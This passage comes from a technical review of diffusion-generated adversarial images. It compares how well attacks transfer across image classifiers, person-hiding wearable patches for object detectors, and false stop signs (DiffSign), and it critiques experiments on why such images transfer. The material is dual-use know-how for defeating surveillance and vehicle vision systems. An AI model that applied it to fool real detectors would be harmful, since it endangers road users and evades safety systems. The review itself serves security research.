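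The results mostly fit this account. APA's images optimised against ResNet-50 fooled each of five other convolutional networks at least 91% of the time, but fooled the transformers ViT-B and Swin-B only 75.6% and 63.8% of the time. DiffAttack's images, also optimised against ResNet-50, fooled VGG-19 75.6% of the time and ViT-B 51.2%.

ConvNeXt is a convolutional network, but its designers borrowed many choices from transformers, Swin in particular. DiffAttack's images made on ResNet-50 fooled ConvNeXt 59.0% of the time, about as often as they fooled Swin-B (56.2%). Images made on ConvNeXt fooled Swin-B more often (88.6%) than ResNet-50 (79.1%). The divide between convolutional networks and transformers therefore seems to be partly one between older and newer designs. A security test that uses only an old surrogate can badly understate the risk. DiffAttack's average transfer rate was 60.8%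 from ResNet-50 and 77.8% from ConvNeXt, although the ConvNeXt images looked worse, with an FID of 73.3.

The images that Zhu and colleagues made by searching for words, however, fooled transformers about as often as convolutional networks. Those optimised against ResNet fooled ViT 91% of the time and Swin-L 88%. We would expect this if the visible content of the images makes them hard to classify.

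### Whether the gains survive a common protocol

Each team chose its own surrogates, targets and rival methods, so the published averages cannot simply be ranked. The benchmark by Wang and colleagues fixes these choices for pixel attacks. Its limit on colour changes would exclude most latent edits, but its results are still useful for comparison. One of its stronger attacks reached 46.3% from ResNet-50 to ViT. From the same surrogate, DiffAttack reached 51.2% on ViT-B, and the best-transferring pixel attack in the DiffAttack study reached 36.1%. The comparison is rough because the test conditions differ, but it suggests that a stronger pixel attack would remove much of DiffAttack's 15-point lead on ViT, while APA, at 75.6%, would still be well ahead.

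Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) come closest to a common protocol for diffusion attacks in *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model*. They reran several earlier methods on the 1,000 photographs and eleven classifiers from the DiffAttack study. For each target classifier, they averaged the results obtained with every other model as the surrogate. They also tested their own query attack, which changes the latent according to the probabilities the target returns and involves no transfer.

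| Method | Misclassified by eleven ordinary classifiers | Misclassified by four adversarially trained classifiers | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched photographs | 10.6% | 16.8% | 57.8 |
| DiffAttack | 60.6% | 56.1% | 65.4 |
| ACA | 61.4% | 64.6% | 64.8 |
| NatADiff | 65.7% | 65.5% | 66.1 |
| APA, approximate gradients | 72.0% | 74.0% | 65.2 |
| APA, full gradients | 82.3% | 83.5% | 72.0 |
| Query attack, up to 720 queries per image | 87.9% | 90.4% | 59.6 |

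APA's advantage in transfer holds up well. Its transfer result of 82.3% is almost the same as the average of about 82% over the four surrogates in the paper by Jiang and colleagues. Its advantage in picture quality does not hold up well, because APA's pictures were better than ACA's by LPIPS, but the strongest version of APA is the worst of the diffusion attacks in the table by FID. LPIPS and FID measure different things, and neither replaces asking people what they see.

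NatADiff is the only method in the table that creates new pictures instead of editing photographs, so its images are the closest to those that Zhu and colleagues made. Its success rate was between 62% and 70% for all eleven targets. However, its prompt names both the true class and a wrong one, so some of the pictures may well show features of both, and people might agree with the classifier's label.

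The query attack beat every transfer attack and had the lowest FID because it used the target model's output probabilities, which an attacker may not be able to get from a car.

Chen, Cheng and colleagues did not include IDATA, and Pan and colleagues' tables for IDATA do not include APA. IDATA's lead of two to four points over DiffAttack therefore rests on one team's comparison, and results for one of the baselines differ between papers. For PI-FGSM, a pixel attack, with Inception-v3 as the surrogate, the DiffAttack and IDATA papers give identical rates on ConvNeXt and ViT-B. On ResNet-50, however, the DiffAttack paper's figures imply a success rate of 62.1%, while the IDATA paper gives 41.7%. This difference of about 20 points is much larger than IDATA's lead, so the lead is weak evidence that IDATA is the stronger attack.

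### Editing by instruction

Song, Go and Jung (2026), in *Discovering Natural Transformation Vulnerabilities in Black-Box Vision Models*, combine parts of both approaches by editing a given photograph with written instructions. A language model proposes a new background, different weather or another surface material, and an image editor makes the change. The method uses the attacked classifier's confidence scores to choose which proposals to keep and combine, with a limit of 100 queries per photograph. The language model also checks that the main object is still there and that the result looks plausible.

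The attack succeeded on between 77.9% and 97.7% of the photographs, depending on the classifier it queried. Images optimised against Swin-B fooled ten other classifiers 52.6% of the time on average, compared with 60.3% for ACA and 55.3% for DiffAttack. (The paper's averages are higher because they include Swin-B itself.) The attack transfers fairly well for a method that never uses a model's gradients, and the changes it makes are simple enough to describe in a sentence.

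Song and colleagues also applied the instructions found for one photograph, unchanged, to 21,500 other photographs of the same classes. Instructions found on ConvNeXt caused errors on 43.8% of the new photographs, averaged over eleven classifiers including ConvNeXt. A simpler version without the structured search still reached 31.3%. The random-word pictures in the Midjourney experiment caused errors at a similar rate. In both cases, many of the errors seem to come from putting a familiar object in an unfamiliar setting, even without a careful search. Neither figure is much evidence about objects that are absent from the image.

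### Classifiers with adversarial training

Adversarial training is the standard way to make a classifier more robust. For each training photograph x with label y, the program looks for the small change δ that does the most harm, then adjusts the model's parameters θ so that it gives the right answer anyway:

min over θ of the average of [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

In adversarial training, ε limits the change to any colour value, as in the pixel attacks described earlier, so the model is trained on pictures almost identical to the original photographs. A latent edit that alters the light or the texture of a surface can change many pixels by much more than ε, and a picture generated from text has no original photograph to be compared with. Adversarial training might still help with such pictures, for instance by discouraging reliance on faint patterns, but the procedure does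 not guarantee it.

Zhu and colleagues describe Swin-L and ConvNeXt-L as adversarially trained, and both misclassified around 90% of the images optimised against ResNet. This is weak evidence about adversarially trained models, because the paper doesn't identify the training method. For the two models, it cites the ordinary architectures and, in one place, an unrelated add-on for image generation.

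The four adversarially trained classifiers in the common comparison are Inception-type networks from work published in 2018, and some were trained on adversarial images made with other models. They gave almost no protection. APA's images fooled them slightly more often than they fooled the ordinary classifiers, and DiffAttack's images fooled them only slightly less often. Part of the reason is that these models are less accurate to begin with, misclassifying 16.8% of the untouched photographs.

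Jiang and colleagues found a different result for an adversarially trained variant of the ViT-B transformer. APA's images, optimised against an ordinary ViT-B, fooled this variant only 42.1% of the time. The same images fooled three of the older adversarially trained models 71% to 74% of the time, and ordinary classifiers 70% to 77%. ACA's images fooled the ViT-B variant 51.1% of the time. A model with some training against small pixel changes can therefore resist latent edits better than an ordinary one.

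That resistance may not extend to larger visible changes. When Song and colleagues queried eight classifiers directly, the two with adversarial training were the easiest to fool, with attack success rates of 95.9% and 97.7%. Both are older Inception-type models, and nobody seems to have tried the same edits on the more resistant transformer.

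## Images optimised against one detector and tested on others

A detector can report no object at all, so an image optimised against one detector might be expected to fail on others more often than an image optimised against a classifier. Researchers have tested this with two kinds of diffusion image. Wearable patches are hiding attacks, meant to make a detector miss the person wearing them, and false road signs are appearing attacks, meant to make it report a sign that isn't there. The patches have transferred unevenly and often poorly, whereas the false signs transferred very well in the one broad comparison published so far.

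### Patches that hide people

Most papers on wearable patches present them as protection against surveillance cameras. Lin, Chu and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion to Confusion*, claim to be the first to make them with a diffusion model. They start with a picture that Stable Diffusion generates from an ordinary prompt, such as one for a dog. They paste it onto the people in a set of photographs, run a surrogate detector on the photographs, and adjust the picture to lower the detector's confidence that it sees a person. In each round they also add noise to the picture and have the generator remove it under the same prompt, so that the picture still looks like a dog.

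Their measure is mean average precision (mAP). A detector's precision is the share of its boxes that are right, and its recall is the share of real objects that it finds. A lower confidence threshold usually gives higher recall and lower precision. Average precision (AP) is the area under the curve of precision p against recall r:

AP = ∫₀¹ p(r) dr

mAP is the mean of AP over all object classes, but the only class that matters here is "person". Lin and colleagues count a detector's own boxes on the unaltered photographs as the right answers, so every detector starts at 100%, and a lower mAP means a stronger attack. An mAP of 60% does not mean that the detector found 60% of the people, because false boxes with high confidence also lower the score.

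Any patch lowers mAP somewhat because it covers part of the person. Random-noise patches reduced the average mAP across nine detectors to 73%, and an unoptimised generated image reduced it to 66%. Transfer should therefore be judged against a baseline of about 66% rather than 100%.

Lin and colleagues optimised a patch against each of the nine detectors and tested it on all nine. The averages below leave out results on the surrogate, the detector that the patch was optimised against.

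| Surrogate | mAP on the surrogate | Average mAP on the other eight | Range on the other eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | 12% | 45% | 30–60% |
| YOLOv3 | 29% | 44% | 23–60% |
| YOLOv3-tiny | 8% | 47% | 32–65% |
| YOLOv4 | 14% | 60% | 52–68% |
| YOLOv4-tiny | 8% | 42% | 23–69% |
| YOLOv5-small | 33% | 40% | 20–60% |
| YOLOv7-tiny | 25% | 44% | 26–60% |
| Faster R-CNN | 38% | 45% | 30–62% |
| Deformable DETR | 22% | 48% | 29–63% |

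The YOLOv4 patch is the clearest failure to transfer. Compared with the unoptimised picture, the optimised patch lowered YOLOv4's mAP from 64% to 14%, but lowered the average of the other eight detectors only from 67% to 60%. Nearly all of the effect of optimisation was therefore specific to YOLOv4. Using a diffusion model is not enough by itself to make an image transfer.

Patches optimised against the other eight surrogates transferred better. They lowered the remaining detectors' average score to between 40% and 48%, roughly 18 to 27 points below the score with the unoptimised picture. The effect was still much weaker than on most of the surrogates themselves. It also varied a lot by target, and a shared name and design family didn't guarantee transfer. The YOLOv4-tiny patch lowered YOLOv3-tiny to 23% but left the full YOLOv4 at 69%, slightly higher than with the unoptimised picture.

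YOLOv4 was hard to fool with patches from any of the other surrogates, which left it at 61% on average. An older pixel-based patch is evidence that YOLOv4 is not simply resistant to patches. Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé made that patch on YOLOv2 in 2019 by changing pixels directly, without a generator. In the comparison by Lin and colleagues, it brought YOLOv4 down to 13%, while the diffusion patch from the same surrogate left YOLOv4 at 60%. Across the eight detectors other than YOLOv2, the average was 22% with the pixel patch and 45% with the diffusion patch.

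The diffusion model did improve the patches' appearance. In a survey of 114 people, 69% of the votes on the diffusion patches were for "natural", compared with 3% for the pixel patch and 14% for patches made with a GAN. The generator limits the search to recognisable pictures, which seems to exclude many of the patterns that work on several detectors. Lin and colleagues also printed their patches on T-shirts, and YOLOv4-tiny's mAP on the wearers fell to about 23% both indoors and outdoors. They report no tests of the printed patches on other detectors.

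Optimising one patch against all nine detectors together brought the average down to 32%, the lowest among the patches tested. This can't count as transfer because no detector was left out of the optimisation.

### Later patch methods

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Natural Adversarial Patch Generation Method Based on Latent Diffusion Model*, trained their own diffusion model on photographs of cats and searched its latent space without a text prompt. They measured mAP in the same way, on five YOLO detectors. The patch they made on YOLOv4 brought that model to 19% and left the other four at 49% to 57%. (A second table in the paper gives 26% for YOLOv4, which narrows the gap without closing it.)

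*DiffPatch* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) lets the user choose the starting picture. It recovers the picture's latent by inversion, then changes the latent within a fixed limit so that the subject stays recognisable. The paper reports an attack success rate, where higher means a stronger attack, but doesn't define it exactly. It appears to be the share of people wearing a patch whom the detector misses.

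In *Diff-NAT*, presented at the 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, Yan, Zou and colleagues also changed the subject of the picture. They argue that a fixed prompt confines the search to, say, pictures of dogs, although the most effective natural-looking picture may show something else. Their method alternates between adjusting the numerical encoding of the subject word and the latent. In their test on the surrogate, YOLOv3, AP was 57% when only the latent changed, 33% when only the word changed, and 23% when both changed, so the choice of subject mattered more than the fine detail, at least in this setting.

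All four studies include a patch made on YOLOv4. Yan and colleagues call the method in *Diffusion to Confusion* DM-NAP.

| Method | Measure | On YOLOv4 | On other detectors | Average on the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DM-NAP | mAP, lower is stronger | 14% | 52–68% (eight detectors) | 60% |
| Latent Diffusion Patch | mAP, lower is stronger | 19% | 49–57% (four) | 54% |
| Diff-NAT | AP, lower is stronger | 14% | 41–53% (five) | 49% |
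| DiffPatch | Success rate, higher is stronger | 50% | 22–58% (ten) | 38% |

The DiffPatch result looks different because two small detectors, YOLOv3-tiny and YOLOv4-tiny, miss many people whatever the patch shows. Even a plain grey patch had a success rate of 25% on one and 30% on the other. Before optimisation, the starting picture had an average success rate of 28% on the ten detectors other than YOLOv4. Optimising it on YOLOv4 raised that average by about ten percentage points and raised the success rate on YOLOv4 itself by 31 points.

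Diff-NAT's YOLOv4 patch transfers somewhat better than DM-NAP's, and its other patches improve on DM-NAP's by more. Its patch made on YOLOv3 brought YOLOv4 down to 25%, almost as low as YOLOv3 itself (23%), whereas DM-NAP's YOLOv3 patch left YOLOv4 at 60%. The Diff-NAT patch made on Faster R-CNN worked about as well on five YOLO models (30% on average) as on Faster R-CNN (32%). A natural-looking patch can therefore transfer well between quite different detectors. A wider choice of subjects may make it easier to find pictures that fool many detectors, but Yan and colleagues tested the method's separate parts only on the surrogate, so their results don't show which part improved the transfer.

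In one test, whether Diff-NAT beats DM-NAP depends on which paper's figure for DM-NAP is used. Yan and colleagues report that DM-NAP's YOLOv4-tiny patch brings YOLOv4-tiny to 23%, and Diff-NAT's brings it to 10%. Lin and colleagues reported 8% for their own DM-NAP patch. The two papers agree to within a point or two for most other pairs of detectors, so a general change of set-up doesn't easily explain the difference.

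DiffPatch was tested on the widest and newest set of detectors, including YOLOv12 and RT-DETR, a faster relative of DETR. The results are mixed evidence for the idea that transformers make good surrogates. The patch made on DETR had the highest average success rate on the other ten detectors, 51%, but the patch made on RT-DETR had the lowest, 34%. Patches made on the other nine detectors averaged between 36% and 41%. The DETR patch had a lower success rate on DETR itself, 47%, and even that is less impressive than it looks, because a grey patch reached 34% on DETR.

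Wang and colleagues also included T-SEA, a pixel-based method designed for transfer. T-SEA's patch and one of the DiffPatch patches both used YOLOv4-tiny as the surrogate. DiffPatch was stronger on the surrogate, at 79% compared with 57%, but on the ten other detectors it averaged 38% and T-SEA averaged 44%. As in the comparison by Lin and colleagues, the better-looking patch transferred less well, though the gap here was only six points.

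The patches work much better on new photographs than on new detectors. With the detector unchanged, the DiffPatch patch that had a 79% success rate on its usual test photographs had rates of 76%, 68% and 86% on three other collections. The detector is listed as YOLOv4 in the paper's text, but the figures match YOLOv4-tiny. A developer who tests a patch on many scenes with one detector would therefore learn little about how well it works on another detector.

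### DiffSign and false road signs

Zhao and colleagues expected it to be harder to make a detector report an object that isn't there than to make it miss one that is. The best evidence on how well diffusion-made signs transfer between detectors comes from Ma and colleagues, who published their DiffSign method in November 2025.

DiffSign begins with a prompt that names the real sign and asks for something unusual on it. The method then adjusts the latent and part of the text guidance to reduce a sum of two terms:

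L = L_similarity + λ · L_detection

The detection term falls as the surrogate, YOLOv5, becomes more confident that the main object is the chosen sign. The similarity term falls as the picture more closely matches, as measured by CLIP, a shortened description that leaves out the sign and keeps only the unusual part. λ sets the balance between the two terms. They are meant to work against each other, so that the detector reports a stop sign while the picture looks less like one to a person.

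For the digital test, Ma and colleagues pasted signs into COCO photographs that contained no stop sign, varying the size, angle and position at random. They made 1,000 scenes and ran eight detectors on them, all of which had learned to label stop signs from COCO. Each figure below is the share of scenes in which the detector reported a stop sign. SIB is the pixel-based method from *Seeing isn't Believing*, by Zhao and colleagues.

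| Detector | NDD without "STOP" | NDD with "STOP" | SIB | DiffSign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 1.8% | 31.0% | 98.6% (surrogate) | 92.8% |
| YOLOv4 | 1.6% | 28.2% | 0.9% | 78.6% |
| YOLOv5 | 8.3% | 39.9% | 0.5% | 82.2% (surrogate) |
| YOLOv11 | 11.9% | 44.4% | 3.0% | 84.4% |
| Faster R-CNN | 36.5% | 71.7% | 20.4% | 99.9% |
| Mask R-CNN | 44.4% | 78.2% | 6.7% | 100% |
| DETR | 11.9% | 45.0% | 4.3% | 42.0% |
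| SSD | 6.0% | 28.1% | 1.8% | 81.8% |
| Average | 15.3% | 45.8% | 17.0% | 82.7% |

These averages include each method's success on its surrogate, the model its images were optimised against, as well as transfer to other models. SIB averages 17.0% across all eight models but only 5.4% without its surrogate, YOLOv3, which accounts for more than two-thirds of the total. DiffSign's average barely changes when its surrogate, YOLOv5, is excluded, going from 82.7% to 82.8%, because its rate on YOLOv5 is 82.2%.

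The paper also lists YOLOv5 as the surrogate for NDD, which is odd because NDD doesn't use a surrogate. Perhaps Ma and colleagues used YOLOv5 to select pictures. Leaving YOLOv5 out changes the results little, giving 16.3% without the word and 46.7% with it.

DiffSign's average is 5.4 times that of NDD without "STOP". (The paper's introduction gives 3.6 times, which doesn't match its table.) Ma and colleagues gave NDD the same prompt as DiffSign, so the comparison is a fair test of what optimisation adds. On the seven detectors other than YOLOv5, optimisation added about 66 points. None of the person patches gained nearly as much on detectors they weren't optimised against.

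The test is less fair to NDD as an attack, because an attacker could try other prompts. Sato and colleagues had found average rates of 68% to 88% for stop signs whose prompts changed only the word. Much of the gap could be because Ma and colleagues sorted the pictures by whether the word was there, while Sato and colleagues relied on the prompt, and because the pasted signs were often small and tilted. Signs with "STOP" did three times as well as those without it, which supports the suspicion that leftover lettering explains some of NDD's original success.

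DiffSign was least effective against DETR, which detected a stop sign in 42.0% of the scenes, slightly fewer than for NDD pictures with "STOP". Ma and colleagues don't explain this, and DETR's rate was 99% in their separate test with printed signs. DETR uses the whole picture, so it might be less likely to detect a sign pasted at random, perhaps onto a sofa or a plate of food, than one on a street, but nobody has tested that explanation.

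At the other extreme, Faster R-CNN and Mask R-CNN detected a stop sign in almost every DiffSign scene. Mask R-CNN is an extension of Faster R-CNN, so their results are not really independent, and both were the detectors most easily fooled by NDD. The result does not depend on these two, because without them and the surrogate, DiffSign still averages 76%, compared with 7% for NDD without the word.

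A more serious uncertainty is that the paper doesn't state how many different signs were used in the 1,000 scenes. If there were only a few, the rates describe those signs well but are weak evidence of how often the method produces one that transfers. Ma and colleagues got the SIB images from the original researchers and had no source code to make new ones for YOLOv5. The difference between 5.4% and 82.8% is too large to dismiss for that reason, but DiffSign and SIB differ in surrogate and age as well as in method.

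### What happens when parts of DiffSign are removed

Ma and colleagues repeated the digital test with one part of the method removed or changed. They used the stop sign and a Chinese speed limit sign, which Stable Diffusion represents poorly.

| Version | Stop sign | Speed limit sign |
|---|---|---|
| No detection term | 0.9% | 0.3% |
| No similarity term | 88.6% | 81.7% |
| No filter to keep the search on the main object | 19.2% | 22.4% |
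| No reference image | 82.2% | 14.6% |
| Starting from an image of the real sign | 85.8% | 82.5% |
| Starting from an image chosen for its style | 66.9% | 65.7% |

The 82.2% for a stop sign with no reference image is the same as DiffSign's rate on YOLOv5 in the main comparison, so for stop signs these tests probably used only the surrogate. They show which parts the attack needs to work at all, but not which parts make it transfer to other detectors.

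Feedback from a detector is clearly necessary. Without the detection term, the rate was 0.9%, lower than NDD's 8.3% on the same detector. This is probably because the similarity term alone pushes the picture away from the sign and removes cues that plain prompting would have left in.

The similarity term was meant to keep the attack from drawing ordinary stop signs. Without it, the attack did slightly better, by about six points, but Ma and colleagues found that the word "STOP" often reappeared in the images. When the attack optimises only the detector's confidence, the easiest way to raise it seems to be to draw a more ordinary stop sign. Such an image would transfer to almost any detector simply because it shows a stop sign.

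For speed limit signs, the detection term alone could not guide Stable Diffusion to a sign that was rare or absent in its training data, and DiffSign's success rate without a reference image was only 14.6%. Starting from a picture of the real sign raised this to 82.5%. DiffSign therefore seems to need fairly accurate information about how the real sign looks, either from the generator's training or from a picture, before it can make a false one.

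### Why the signs transfer better than the patches

DiffSign's signs worked about as well on other detectors as on the surrogate they were optimised against, while most patches lost much of their effect. The tests of signs and patches use different measures, so they don't show exactly how much better the signs transfer. Both methods depend on a diffusion model and feedback from one detector, so neither of these explains the difference.

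One difference between patches and false signs is how much of the object the attacker controls. A patch covers part of a person's body and leaves the head and legs visible. To hide the person, the patch has to outweigh those visible features, which each detector may weight differently. A false sign is the whole object, so only the background can count against it.

The goals also differ. There may be many ways to lower one detector's confidence in a person, and most of them need not affect another detector. A false sign has to contain features that a detector associates with stop signs, and all eight detectors learned such features from the same COCO photographs. None of them had to distinguish stop signs from other road signs, so a picture that fools one may well fool the rest.

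The attack's goal can't fully explain the difference in transfer, because SIB is also an appearing attack aimed at "stop sign" on a detector trained on COCO, and it barely transferred. SIB changes pixels and can use patterns that affect only YOLOv3, whereas DiffSign is limited to images that Stable Diffusion can generate, starting from a prompt that names the sign. Stable Diffusion and the surrogate detector were trained separately, so a cue that both associate with the sign's name is more likely to work on other detectors too. The person patches lack this advantage because a picture of a dog has no particular connection with the absence of a person.

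That general cue may just be a visible resemblance. In another test, Ma and colleagues made three signs for each kind of prompt and checked by eye that only the intended features had changed. The success rate was 82% for changes to the text, 71% for the pattern, 69% for the colour, 62% for the shape and 54% for all four. The 82% rate for text matches the YOLOv5 rate in the main comparison, so the signs in that comparison probably differed from real ones mainly in the word, and may still have been red octagons. Visible content also seemed to explain much of the transfer of the images Zhu and colleagues made by searching for words.

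The 54% is still far above the 0% to 6% that Sato and colleagues measured for NDD on YOLOv5 with all four features changed. Optimisation can evidently make YOLOv5 report a stop sign in a picture with none of the four features. But Ma and colleagues give no transfer rates for those pictures, and they call the reasons for the transfer "poorly understood". The most useful missing result is a comparison, across the eight detectors, between signs with every feature changed and equally strange signs that had not been optimised to make YOLOv5 detect them as stop signs.

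## Experiments on why the images transfer

Sato and colleagues think their images work because diffusion models reproduce non-robust features, which are cues that help a model predict a label but mean nothing to people. If many vision models have learned the same cues, one picture can fool all of them. The results so far also fit other explanations. The generator and the detectors may have learned the same accidental patterns because some of their training photographs were the same. The pictures may still contain visible traces of a stop sign. What the generator learned about the object may also matter, whatever kind of cue fools the detector.

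Several of these explanations may be true at once, but they have different consequences for defense. An attack that depends on shared photographs should fail against a carmaker's model trained on private footage. One that depends on visible traces should succeed less often against a model that can distinguish stop signs from similar objects. An attack that depends on non-robust features would be harder to defend against, because ordinary training rewards a model for using them.

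### The robustified classifier

To test for non-robust features, Sato and colleagues compared a normal classifier with a "robustified" one, using a method that Ilyas and colleagues published in 2019. The method starts with a classifier that has already had adversarial training and so relies less on non-robust features. Let g(x) be the list of numbers that this classifier computes from a photograph x just before it chooses a label. For each training photograph, a program starts from an unrelated picture, such as random noise, and adjusts it to find the picture x_r that minimises

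‖g(x) − g(x_r)‖₂

The new picture contains the features that the robust classifier responds to in the original and, ideally, little else. A second classifier then trains in the ordinary way on the new pictures, with the original labels. Its training set doesn't include the original photographs, so it should have little chance to learn their non-robust features.

Sato and colleagues did this with objects cut out of COCO photographs, 500 for each label, and trained a normal classifier on unaltered cut-outs. Both were ResNet-50 networks. These are the shares of generated pictures that each labelled as stop signs:

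| Generator | Robustified, plain prompt | Robustified, all four features changed | Normal, plain prompt | Normal, all four features changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 2 | 100% | 34% | 100% | 70% |
| Stable Diffusion 2 | 78% | 58% | 80% | 66% |
| DeepFloyd IF | 100% | 92% | 100% | 98% |
| Average | 93% | 61% | 93% | 78% |

The averages support the non-robust-feature explanation. Both classifiers recognised 93% of the pictures from plain prompts, so the robustified one was not simply worse at recognising stop signs. When the prompts changed every feature, its rate fell to 61%, while the normal classifier's fell to 78%. The pictures seem to contain information that the normal classifier can use and the robustified one can't.

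However, the robustified classifier still labelled most of the pictures as stop signs, including 92% of those made with DeepFloyd IF. If it really ignores non-robust features, they account for only about 17 of the normal classifier's 78 percentage points, and something else accounts for the other 61.

Most of the 17-point difference between the normal and robustified classifiers comes from DALL-E 2. The normal classifier labelled 35 of DALL-E 2's 50 pictures as stop signs, and the robustified one labelled 17. With 50 pictures from each of the other two generators, the counts were 33 and 29 for Stable Diffusion 2, and 49 and 46 for DeepFloyd IF. Chance could easily explain these two smaller differences.

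The result may also depend on which normal classifier Sato and colleagues trained. For their general test of classifiers, they trained another ResNet-50 in the same way. With every feature changed, it labelled 42% of DALL-E 2's pictures as stop signs, 56% of Stable Diffusion 2's and 90% of DeepFloyd IF's. The average is 63%, almost the same as for the robustified classifier. On DALL-E 2's pictures, the two normal classifiers differed by 28 points, not much less than the 36 points between the normal and robustified ones. They report only one robustified classifier, so it is unclear how much of the gap would remain if they trained another.

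The results for fire hydrants look stronger, but the whole difference between the two classifiers comes from pictures made with DeepFloyd IF. On average, the robustified classifier's rate fell from 81% to 24%, and the normal one's from 97% to 55%. (The paper gives the normal classifier's average drop as 39 points, but its figures for the three generators average 42.) On pictures from DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion 2, the normal classifier's rate fell slightly more than the robustified one's.

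The method failed for horses, as the robustified classifier recognised only 26% of the pictures from plain prompts. Sato and colleagues found that the robustified training pictures didn't look like horses. They suggest the method may not suit COCO cut-outs, since Ilyas and colleagues developed it on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes.

Even on CIFAR-10, a robustified classifier may still use non-robust features. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, trained classifiers on robustified CIFAR-10 pictures and attacked them with small pixel changes. A strong standard attack reduced one classifier's accuracy to about 12%, so that classifier must still have relied heavily on cues that small changes can destroy. Some of the 61% in the stop-sign test may therefore come from non-robust features that the procedure failed to remove, so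 the test is weak evidence both for and against the explanation.

### Whether diffusion models learn non-robust features

Non-robust features can explain the attack only if a diffusion model learns them from its training pictures and reproduces them in new ones. Li and colleagues tested something close to the first step. They made one version of CIFAR-10 with only robust features, using the method above, and another with only non-robust features, using an ordinary classifier instead of the robust one. The pictures in the second version look like noise to people.

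They then trained four kinds of model on each version. One was an ordinary classifier, which learns from labels. The other three learn without labels: one by matching altered copies of the same picture, one by filling in hidden parts of pictures, and one, a diffusion model, by removing noise. Li and colleagues measured how well a simple classifier could read the label from each model's internal features, and compared this with the same kind of model trained on the original photographs:

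relative usefulness = accuracy after training on the extracted features / accuracy after training on the original photographs

The lowest ratio among the four kinds of model was 0.79 for robust features and 0.31 for non-robust ones. Non-robust features were useful to the ordinary classifier but much less useful to the other three, including the diffusion model. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to one way of training.

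This counts against the explanation that Sato and colleagues favour, but doesn't rule it out. A diffusion model might reproduce a pattern in its pictures even if its internal features don't separate the classes. The model in this experiment also learned without text, whereas a text-to-image generator learns from captions. If thousands of pictures have "stop sign" in their captions, the generator can link the words to any regularity those pictures share, even a faint one.

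Diffusion models trained on ordinary photographs learn features useful for recognition. *Representation Learning in Diffusion and Flow-based Model* (2026), a survey, describes work in which a simple classifier could predict an object's class from a diffusion model's internal features, although the model was not trained for recognition. The overlap with recognition models is far from complete. In *Unifying Contrastive and Generative Objectives for Visual Understanding and Text-to-Image Generation* (2026), the text-to-image generator FLUID had much weaker features for recognition than CLIP, while models aligned with CLIP during training closed the gap. Together with the results from Li and colleagues, this suggests that the features that generators and classifiers share may be mostly ones that people can see too.

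Li and colleagues also found that pixel attacks transferred well between three ordinary classifiers with different architectures, but poorly between models trained in different ways, even when the architecture was the same. The five detectors in the NDD test all learned from COCO's labels, so either non-robust features or visible ones could explain their agreement. A more informative test, which nobody seems to have published, would try the pictures on a classifier built on a model that first learned by filling in hidden parts of photographs. If the pictures fooled it about as often, visible features would be the more likely cause.

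According to *Natural Jammers* (2026), non-robust features mislead standard classifiers on a substantial fraction of ordinary photographs, and suppressing these features restores some of the correct answers. The study also found that the features work only when fine detail lines up with the spatial structure of the picture. Geometric changes easily disrupt individual features, but others take over, so the overall effect persists. An adversarial image that still works after being resized or tilted therefore doesn't necessarily rely on coarse, visible cues, although reliance on such cues would be the simpler explanation.

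### Shared training data

DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion 2 may have been trained partly on COCO photographs, as the detectors were. To test whether this could explain the attack, Sato and colleagues used three small public datasets, MNIST (handwritten digits), FashionMNIST (items of clothing) and CIFAR-10. They split each dataset randomly into two halves and trained a simple classifier and a small diffusion model on each half. They then generated 100 images per class with each diffusion model and tested both classifiers on them.

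If shared pictures were the cause, a classifier should do much better with pictures from the diffusion model trained on its own half. The accuracies were:

| Dataset | Classifier 1, same half | Classifier 1, other half | Classifier 2, same half | Classifier 2, other half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| FashionMNIST | 98% | 99% | 93% | 94% |
| CIFAR-10 | 71% | 67% | 67% | 64% |

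The differences range from 0 to 4 points. Sato and colleagues conclude that non-robust features cause the transfer and that shared data does not. However, the differences are largest on CIFAR-10, the only one of the three datasets made up of colour photographs of varied scenes. Both classifiers did slightly better there with shared data.

The first half of their conclusion is too strong because two random halves of one dataset share almost everything except the individual pictures. The same people collected and labelled both halves, and both contain any pattern that runs through the dataset. The test can show that the models didn't agree merely because they had memorised the same pictures, but not whether a generator and a detector agree because both learned what COCO photographs of stop signs tend to look like.

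The second half of the claim doesn't follow from the test either, because the pictures were ordinary digits, clothes, animals and vehicles with no features removed. A classifier can recognise an ordinary digit without a hidden cue.

The experiment is also small. Each half contains at most 30,000 tiny pictures, while a commercial generator may learn from hundreds of millions of captioned pictures from the web, some of them many times. Sato and colleagues cite earlier work which found that diffusion models memorise some of their training images and can reproduce them. The finding that a small model doesn't copy digits is therefore weak evidence about whether a large one would copy a street photograph that appears on hundreds of websites.

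The printed images that worked on a Tesla are more relevant. If Tesla trained its model mainly on its own footage, their success suggests that shared training photographs don't fully explain why the images transfer.

### Generators that write well

Sato and colleagues also asked whether generators that can draw legible text make more effective adversarial images. They had the three diffusion models and BigSleep, the older GAN, draw five words, with 20 pictures per word, and ran a text-recognition program on the pictures. The score was the edit distance between the requested word and the recognised text, which is the number of letters that have to change, scaled from 0 (identical) to 1 (completely different).

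DeepFloyd IF rendered text best, followed by DALL-E 2, Stable Diffusion 2 and BigSleep. The average rates at which detectors recognized these models' stop signs followed the same order. Sato and colleagues suggest that a generator that can reproduce intricate detail such as lettering may also be better at reproducing faint non-robust features, but they add that the evidence is not enough to establish this.

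Four generators are very few for a correlation. BigSleep produced poor pictures of every kind, so its last place in both rankings is unsurprising. The other three would be in the same order in both rankings by chance one time in six. The match also depends on the choice of pictures. With every feature changed, Stable Diffusion 2 did far better than DALL-E 2. Over the published kinds of prompt, Stable Diffusion 2 has a higher average than DALL-E 2 for fire hydrants and the highest average of those three generators for horses.

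General picture quality could produce the same pattern. For stop signs, the generators rank in the same order with plain prompts, which contain no attack. A better generator may draw both clearer letters and more convincing signs, and the detectors may be responding to the signs rather than the letters.

### Visible traces of the object

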